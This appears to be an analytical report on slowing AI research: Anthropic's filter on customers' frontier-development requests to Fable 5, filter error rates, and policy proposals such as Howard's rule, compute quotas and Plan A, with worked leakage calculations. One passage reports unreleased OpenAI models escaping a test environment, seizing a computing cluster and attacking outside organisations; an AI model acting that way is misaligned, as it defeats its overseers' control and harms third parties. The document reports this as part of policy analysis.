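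The national security argument is a good reason to restrict some foreign customers, but not to give an American university less help. Anthropic's original safety argument was about developers with weaker safeguards, but the filter restricts requests by subject, regardless of how careful the customer is. The commercial argument fits the rule best, because Anthropic's API documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, defines the category as requests that could help develop competing AI models.

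Mowshowitz considers the commercial motive legitimate and suspects that Anthropic had both motives. He also points out that the realistic alternative to a filtered Fable 5 was no public release, which would have left researchers with Opus 4.8 for everything.

But he noticed a tension in how Anthropic described the model's research ability. The company judged that the model was far from replacing its own researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Yet it thought the model was good enough at AI research to keep that ability from rivals. Both judgements can be right, because a model can help a lot without doubling the pace. If so, the model was also speeding up Anthropic's own research, which the filter did not address.

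### What 0.03% of traffic can show

The estimate suggests that very few customers asked for the most sensitive kinds of help, but 0.1% of organisations could still include many AI developers. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers, and 0.1% of 300,000 is 300, far more than the number of companies at the frontier.

The revenue could also be large enough to matter. If flagged requests brought in revenue in proportion to their traffic, they would account for 0.03% of Anthropic's sales, or about $3.5 million in the second quarter of 2026. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was worth $600 a day in August. At that rate, $3.5 million would pay for about 60 people's use every day of the quarter. The $3.5 million estimate is probably too high for Fable 5 alone, which accounted for only part of Anthropic's sales.

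The amount of traffic is also a poor measure of its effect on progress. One good answer about how to divide a model between chips could speed up progress more than thousands of routine requests. An improvement like the one Karpathy's agent found could save three times the whole $3.5 million on a $100 million training run.

The figure also leaves out most of the outside channel, because it covers only work that Anthropic meant to restrict. It presumably excludes most autoresearch on small models, as well as experiments that people run with other companies' models. Anthropic made the estimate for the hidden safeguard and removed the number when it revised the system card. The visible filter probably affects a larger share, since Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden so that it could use a narrower filter.

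The estimate is more useful for judging how much the restriction costs Anthropic. Losing all the flagged requests would hardly reduce its revenue, although some annoyed customers might take the rest of their business elsewhere. A developer can therefore restrict some outside research and still collect nearly all the revenue and usage data from its product.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has kept the restriction for its most capable public models. These are the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and the system card:

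| Model | Filter for frontier development | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch | Hidden | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer |
| Fable 5, after the reversal | Visible | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Fable 5.1 | Visible | An Opus model may answer |
| Opus 5 | None | Not applicable |
| Opus 5.5 | Visible | Opus 5 answers |

In the API, the default is to refuse the request, and the customer can choose to have another model answer it.

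The help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 still lists distributed training and chip design as examples of restricted work, but it no longer mentions pretraining pipelines and now includes low-level code for "certain non-standard chips". The phrase probably refers to chips such as Huawei's, given what Anthropic said about adversaries. Since these are only examples, pretraining work may still trigger the filter.

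Opus 5 is a strong alternative for outsiders. On PostTrainBench, Opus 5 with Intology's Locus system beat Fable 5, so good tools more than made up for the weaker model. The benchmark's tasks involve small models, and Opus 5 might be further behind Fable 5 on large training systems.

The restriction therefore works mainly as a delay. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic says performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work, has the filter, but its flagged requests go to Opus 5, which is better than Opus 4.8. If Anthropic continues this way, outsiders will get increasingly capable help with frontier development, one or two models behind what the company's own staff can use.

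### Other companies' rules and OpenAI's loss of access

Anthropic was right that bans on competing models are common. In 2025, OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Google had a similar rule for the Gemini API. Meta's early Llama licences forbade using the models' output to improve other language models, but Meta dropped that ban in 2024. A contractual ban is much weaker than a filter that checks every request. Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters, taken together, were almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model.

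Anthropic had already enforced its terms against a rival without using a filter. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and that this broke its terms. OpenAI said that testing other companies' systems was standard practice, and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

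Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Later that month, the two companies published safety evaluations of each other's models. Such testing is hard to separate from model development in practice, because a test that shows where Claude writes better code also shows OpenAI what to improve.

Cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude was more a commercial dispute than an attempt to slow AI down. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the coding start-up Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's later plan to withdraw its models from Cursor had much the same rationale. Losing Claude didn't stop OpenAI's research, since it had strong coding models of its own. A cut-off does more harm to a smaller developer with no comparable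 model.

### Telling frontier research from ordinary work

In the OpenAI case, Anthropic knew who the customer was. A filter usually has to guess a customer's purpose from the text and files that reach the model, and frontier research uses much of the same code as ordinary machine learning:

| Request | Possible ordinary purpose | Possible frontier purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Write a pretraining pipeline | A student trains a small chatbot | A company prepares a $100 million training run |
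| Spread training over several chips | A hospital trains an image classifier | A developer trains its next flagship model |
| Speed up a calculation on a chip | A start-up cuts the cost of its app | A developer makes a new type of chip usable for training |

The two purposes often differ in scale, but customers don't have to reveal the scale of their work. Someone can perfect a method on two chips and later run it on 20,000. Even an honest account of the scale may not help. The Muon optimizer, for example, was first used on a tiny model and later helped train very large ones. A filter that allowed small experiments would have allowed Muon, but blocking them would stop a great deal of teaching and academic work.

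Much frontier research, such as filtering training data, grading answers and building practice environments, also looks like ordinary office programming. Anthropic's examples include none of these tasks, and a rival could get a lot of help with them without mentioning a new language model.

The rarity of frontier requests makes the filter's job harder. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that really concern frontier development, $s$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of all other requests that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged requests that are correctly flagged is

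$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 0.03%, and the filter catches 90% of requests that concern frontier development but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other requests. Then 21% of the flagged requests would concern frontier development. Raising that share to 90% would require the filter to wrongly flag no more than about three in every 100,000 other requests.

We don't know the real error rates. Anthropic reported few false positives in this category as of September, but warned that the filter can flag harmless machine learning work. Its filters also check everything the model reads, so a file or search result can trigger one even if the user's message is harmless. The biology filter was far too broad at first, and flagged the question "What is protein?" the day after launch.

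Anthropic now charges API customers for requests that this filter refuses before the model has written anything, partly to discourage people from probing it. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a million probes of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000, which might deter a student but not a company with a training budget in the hundreds of millions.

Anthropic could make the restriction more precise by checking who its customers are. It gives verified organisations more access for security and biology research, but its help pages list no such programme for AI research. One would be awkward to run, because many of the people best qualified to join work for competitors. It could still help universities and safety groups, whose work Anthropic has less commercial reason to block.

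Identity checks don't stop customers who hide who they are, as in the alleged Chinese distillation campaigns. Filtering requests by their content can catch some of those users. A company that wants to keep determined rivals out therefore needs both methods, and will probably still miss some rivals.

### The reverse of an internal-use limit

The Fable 5 rule restricts customers but not Anthropic's staff, so it does not affect the direct loop, which probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. It reduces only the outside-research channel, and only for some kinds of work on some models. Howard's counter-proposal would restrict the leading company's staff instead.

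A filter like Fable 5's could also support an internal-use limit by stopping a company under the limit from using a rival's model for its research instead. Sellers have a commercial reason to refuse rivals' research requests and would lose little revenue by doing so. But every strong model on sale would need a similar filter, and anyone with enough chips could still use open-weight models.

A limit on a developer's internal use of its models would be easier to apply than a filter on customers, because the developer knows what its employees work on and which computers they use. For example, the developer could keep coding agents off the research cluster without interpreting each request. The limit would be harder to apply to projects that serve both research and products, such as faster code for running models.

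Restrictions on customers can also push research elsewhere. Lambert wrote that the Fable 5 dispute had made his colleagues more determined to build open models that they could trust and modify. If any of them succeed, outsiders will have research tools that Anthropic can't filter, which would increase the leakage from a later internal-use limit.

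## Proposals to slow AI research without stopping release

Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 limited its customers' AI research but not its own staff's. Several proposals from 2026 would do roughly the opposite, slowing research inside the leading companies while the public kept access to their models. Each proposal leaves different feedback loops in place, and one proposal might speed up research.

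### Jeremy Howard's rule

Under Howard's proposal, the company with the top-ranked model must agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, and everyone else should have access to it (quoted in full in Willison, 2026). Howard wrote that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," though he opposes a slowdown himself.

His claim is partly true, because while one company is ahead, only that company can move the frontier. But the rule would only slow the frontier, since it takes away just one of the leader's tools. The company keeps its researchers, customers and chips, and people were improving AI models long before the models could help. It also keeps its second-best model. Had the rule applied in June, Anthropic's researchers could have switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

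The rule also gives the leader's closest rival the best research tool on the market. Suppose a company makes 2 units of progress a month when AI helps with its research and 1.3 when it doesn't. A rival three months behind has 6 units to make up and gains 0.7 a month on the leader, so it catches up in about nine months. Once it moves ahead, the rule applies to it instead, and the old leader can use the new leader's model. The two companies then keep swapping places, and each spends half its time under the restriction, so both average 1.65 units a month.

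With $n$ equally strong companies, each one leads for $1/n$ of the time, and the frontier's pace is

$$\frac{1.3 + 2(n-1)}{n}$$

This comes to 1.77 for three companies and 1.86 for five. With $n$ companies, Howard's rule achieves only $1/n$ of the slowdown that a limit on every company would. It works best when one company is far ahead and worst when several are close together, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in 2026.

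These figures assume that followers can keep up their pace without a fast-moving leader to copy. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project doubts this. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, he argues that much Chinese progress copies American progress, so the most effective way to slow China is to slow the United States. Epoch AI gives a reason to expect a lot of copying. If developers spend most of their research compute on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can get the same result with a fraction of the compute. This helps followers catch up with the leader but not get ahead, so they would probably swap places more slowly than the example suggests.

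A bigger problem is that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid first place. Howard didn't specify a ranking, and public rankings mostly cover released models. A company could build a model better than the leader's, keep it private and let its researchers use it freely. Fist and Khan, researchers at the Institute for Progress, write that companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. To work, the rule would have to cover unreleased models too.

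If it did, it would achieve Howard's other aim of avoiding a dangerous imbalance of power. The leader would gain little from holding a model back, since its own researchers couldn't use it, and the public would usually have access to the best model in existence.

### Sharing internal models with rivals

Another 2026 proposal, internal model transparency, would let every company keep using AI for research. But once a company started using a model internally, it would have to serve the same model to researchers at competing companies.

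The proposal is meant to change companies' incentives. Suppose Anthropic has the better coding model and Google DeepMind has the better scientific one. Anthropic can use its coding model to build a scientific model that beats DeepMind's. If DeepMind could use the same coding model, Anthropic would lose that advantage, and DeepMind would build the better scientific model if it also had better scientific data. Each company would then prefer to let others pay for research tools and to spend its own money elsewhere. The proposal's author therefore expects companies to invest less in automating research, which would slow progress without a speed limit.

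Whether this works depends on how much the tools earn from customers. Suppose a better coding model costs a company $2 billion to develop, gives it a research advantage worth $3 billion, and earns $1 billion from sales. The company would build the model if it could keep it from rivals, but not if it had to share it with them. If sales would bring in $4 billion, the company would build it either way.

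The second case looks closer to reality. The author concedes that coding models are a huge source of revenue, and that the policy would weaken only one reason to build them. Besides paying for research compute, public release therefore undermines this proposal by giving companies a reason to build the tools that the policy is supposed to discourage.

The author also admits that the policy would probably speed up AI progress as a whole at first, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. That could make a later slowdown harder, since more companies would have to agree to it. Even the frontier might speed up, because each leading company could use whichever model was best at a particular kind of work and collect that model's answers for distillation.

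Enforcement would be simpler than inspecting data centres, because a regulator would mainly have to check that rivals get the same model as the company's own staff. The regulator would still need to decide which companies qualify, and to stop developers from charging prohibitive prices or from secretly weakening the model, as Anthropic did at first with some requests to Fable 5.

Sharing models with rivals might also improve safety. The Institute for Progress says that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. According to the sharing proposal, safety teams at other companies might have found problems that OpenAI missed. That could justify giving outside testers access even if sharing models with rivals doesn't slow AI research.

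### Moving chips and researchers towards customers

In its August plan, the Institute for Progress asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and to set thresholds for shifting chips and staff towards safety work or serving customers. The institute doesn't recommend slowing research now.

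Fist and Khan hope that concrete thresholds will help people who disagree about the future to compromise. Someone who expects automation to have little effect can accept a threshold that they think research will never reach. But the proposal doesn't slow the direct loop until someone notices that research has crossed the threshold. In August the institute itself found mixed evidence of faster progress. Anthropic's tests suggested a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but it needed access to internal data to do so. A threshold that relied on public tests could have taken effect months late.

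The plan is meant to protect companies' income. The institute wants the guidelines to preserve companies' "commercial viability", and it wants near-term policies to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI. It says that under its version of pacing, research might still improve AI much faster than it does today.

An internal-use limit takes AI workers off research but lets human researchers continue their experiments. The institute's plan could also move those researchers and the chips they use for experiments to other work, so it might slow research more at first. Later, the extra sales could pay for new chips, some of which would go to research that the thresholds allow.

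One reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that the plan also calls for extending America's lead in AI, which seems to require more of the research that the plan might later restrict. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because several of the recommendations for extending the lead would slow competitors, for example through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. But others would help America build power supplies and data centres. Without a limit on research compute, companies could use some of that capacity to speed up frontier AI research.

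Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies a similar approach to international agreements. It favours limiting capabilities that pose major risks, permitting those that are generally useful and encouraging those that help to manage AI's dangers. This could leave most products on sale. The approach is difficult to apply to coding agents, which are both very useful products and one of the main tools for automating AI research.

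Other proposals regulate the chips directly. Kokotajlo suggests requiring frontier companies to use at least 80% of their compute for customers and at most 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. His estimate is reasonable if the pace of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, because cutting the share from 50% to 20% would then slow research by 37%.

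AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a variant in which the government sets minimum shares for outside customers and for safety research, and companies can use the rest to improve their models.

Research compute can grow even as its share of the total falls, if the total grows fast enough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts a year later. If OpenAI had cut research from half of its capacity to 20% during 2025, its research compute would still have risen from 0.3 to 0.38 gigawatts. The slowdown would therefore probably be largest at the beginning and shrink as customers paid for new data centres.

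An absolute cap would prevent this. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on each company's internal research compute, with a progressive tax below it. Once a company reached the cap, extra sales could pay for more staff or chips to serve customers, but not for more research compute. Of the rules for individual companies discussed here, this one does the most to close the revenue channel while leaving products on the market.

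Kokotajlo thinks a quota would be relatively easy to enforce, because inspectors would only need to know roughly what kind of work a data centre does. But it could be unclear which chips to count as a company's own. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic pays for the computing that its cloud partners use to serve Claude, while before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for the computing behind Microsoft's versions of its models. Counting such chips differently could change estimates of a company's compute by 10% to 25%. A company might get closer to the 80% requirement just by putting a partner's chips on its own books.

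### AI 2040's Plan A

Plan A goes much further, because it covers training and the world's supply of AI chips as well as internal use. The AI Futures Project published it on 9 July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The project puts the chance of something like this happening at 5% to 20%.

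In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would enforce the deal by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracking down about 98.5% of existing ones and keeping them all in data centres that each side can audit. Existing companies would still train and sell models, but only up to a capability ceiling that the countries would raise together. The project estimates that a secret programme using the missing 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce a runaway acceleration.

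Plan A also separates the chips used to serve customers from those used for research. Engineers would modify existing data centres so they could run finished models but not do large training runs. Companies would build new centres for research and publish what happens there, including their training methods. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme could build the new system in 6 to 18 months. Customers could keep using today's models during that time if the equipment for modifying data centres were ready.

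This arrangement addresses the revenue channel without banning products. Customers' money can still buy chips, but a company can't move the chips that serve customers into a large training run, and the ceiling limits what it can train in the research centres. Companies could presumably still learn from users' reactions, though large-scale training on those reactions would happen in a monitored centre. Open publication would strengthen the outside-research channel, since anyone could read about the latest methods.

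Some critics think this last channel is the main weakness of the plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the online discussion, one commenter argued that researchers could find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress and to get most AI improvement from larger training runs.

A contributor to the plan suggested the reverse, a variant called Plan A*. It would let algorithms keep improving but heavily restrict the supply of chips, which the contributor thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. It would restrict the revenue channel more than Plan A does, because companies can't use extra income to buy chips that nobody is allowed to make. It would also make AI more expensive for customers.

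| Proposal | A company's own use of AI for research | Income that buys research compute | Outsiders' research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard's rule | Leader can't use its top model | Open | Open, with the leader's model |
| Internal model transparency | Open | Open | Rivals also get internal models |
| Institute for Progress | Limited above a risk threshold | Open, though some chips move to customers | Open |
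| 80/20 rule | Open, within 20% of compute | Open, but a fifth of chips at most | Open |
| Hard cap on research compute | Open, below the cap | Closed at the cap | Open |
| Plan A | Slowed by agreement | Buys chips, under a capability ceiling | Open, with large experiments monitored |

### A worked example of leakage

Leakage, the share of the acceleration that survives a limit, was 30% in the earlier example, where the frontier advanced at a pace of 1 without release or internal use, 1.3 with release alone and 2 with both. All three inputs are assumptions. To see how much they matter, let $R$ be the factor by which release alone speeds up progress, and let $F$ be the further factor that internal use adds. Then

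$$\text{leakage} = \frac{R-1}{RF-1}$$

In the example, $R$ is 1.3 and $F$ is about 1.54. The evidence from Anthropic suggests an $F$ of about 1.7, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 2.4. Nobody has measured $R$, so the rows of this table are guesses:

| Effect of release alone | $F$ = 1.2 | $F$ = 1.7 | $F$ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster ($R$ = 1.1) | 31% | 11% | 6% |
| 30% faster ($R$ = 1.3) | 54% | 25% | 14% |
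| Twice as fast ($R$ = 2) | 71% | 42% | 26% |

The whole range, from 6% to 71%, is consistent with the direct evidence on internal use. Better measurements of how much Claude helps Anthropic's researchers would only partly narrow that range, because the uncertainty about release is at least as important.

Leakage can be high even when release has only a small effect. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration from AI. If that means its $F$ was 1, a limit on internal use would have had no speedup to remove, so leakage was 100% even if release sped up its research by only 1%.

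With the original inputs, Howard's rule would have a leakage of 77% if three companies were tied, since the frontier would advance at 1.77. Leakage can also exceed 100%. It would be 110% if companies had to share their internal models and the pace rose from 2 to 2.1.

### Why the effects don't add up

Measuring each channel separately and adding the results would give the wrong answer, because release and internal use reinforce each other.

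Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this with a standard formula from economics. If $L$ is the amount of research labour and $K$ is the amount of compute, both relative to today's, a simple version is

$$\text{pace} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{-0.2} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{-0.2}\right)^{-5}$$

With today's compute, even unlimited AI labour would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Suppose that internal use supplies all the extra labour and release pays for all the extra compute:

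| | Inputs double | Inputs rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| More labour only (internal use) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| More compute only (release) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| More of both | 2 | 10 |
| Leakage under an internal-use limit | 40% | 20% |

In the tenfold case, adding the two separate gains would predict a pace of about 4.5, less than half the true figure. Limiting either internal use or release would remove the joint effect. The two are equally important in this example, so the 20% leakage doesn't mean that release is four times less important than internal use.

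Slower research would also reduce the income from release. Effective compute has recently grown about 13.5-fold a year, while AI companies' revenue has tripled each year. If a limit cut the growth of effective compute from a pace of 2 to 1.3, effective compute would grow about 5.4-fold a year. If revenue grew only because models improved, it would double each year instead of tripling, so after one year companies would have about a third less income than without the limit.

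That is probably an overestimate for an industry-wide limit, since revenue also grows as people find new uses for existing models. A limit on a single company could cause a larger loss, because its customers could switch to a competitor whose models were still improving quickly.

Leakage also depends on what a company does with the chips that its own agents no longer use. Suppose the agents had been using 10% of research compute. Giving those chips to human researchers would increase the compute for experiments by 11% and, under the square-root assumption, make research about 5% faster. The pace under the limit would rise from 1.3 to 1.37, and leakage would rise from 30% to 37%.

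Using the chips to serve customers instead would bring no such gain at first, but it would earn the company more money for later research. Howard's rule leaves this choice to the company. The Institute for Progress would encourage companies to use the chips for customers or safety work, and Plan A's modified data centres would make large training runs on those chips impossible.

### Loops that take weeks and loops that take years

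Because new computing capacity usually takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, the direct loop can repeat many times before the revenue loop completes once.

Imagine a direct loop that takes six weeks and adds 5% to the pace of research each time, and a revenue loop that takes 18 months and adds 50%. The pace without either stays at 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how leakage changes with time:

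| | Direct loop alone | Revenue loop alone | Both | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1.48 | 1 | 1.48 | 0% |
| After three years | 3.56 | 2.25 | 8 | 18% |
| After three years, if the direct loop stops adding speed after the first | 1.48 | 2.25 | 3.32 | 54% |

The last row represents a research workforce that runs short of compute. In that case, adding AI researchers makes little difference, and most of the later gains come from chips that customers paid for.

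There is some evidence that compute has a large effect on AI progress over several years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how the length of tasks that AI can complete depends on compute growth. Using OpenAI's projection of its future compute, it finds that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the recent trend suggests. If slower compute growth can cause a delay that long, losing the sales that pay for much of that compute could also cause a substantial delay.

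The effect of a limit therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts. The Institute for Progress's plan would have its strongest effect in the first months, when companies moved existing chips from research to customers. If the limit lasted for years, the government would need to keep checking how much of the new capacity paid for by customers went to research.
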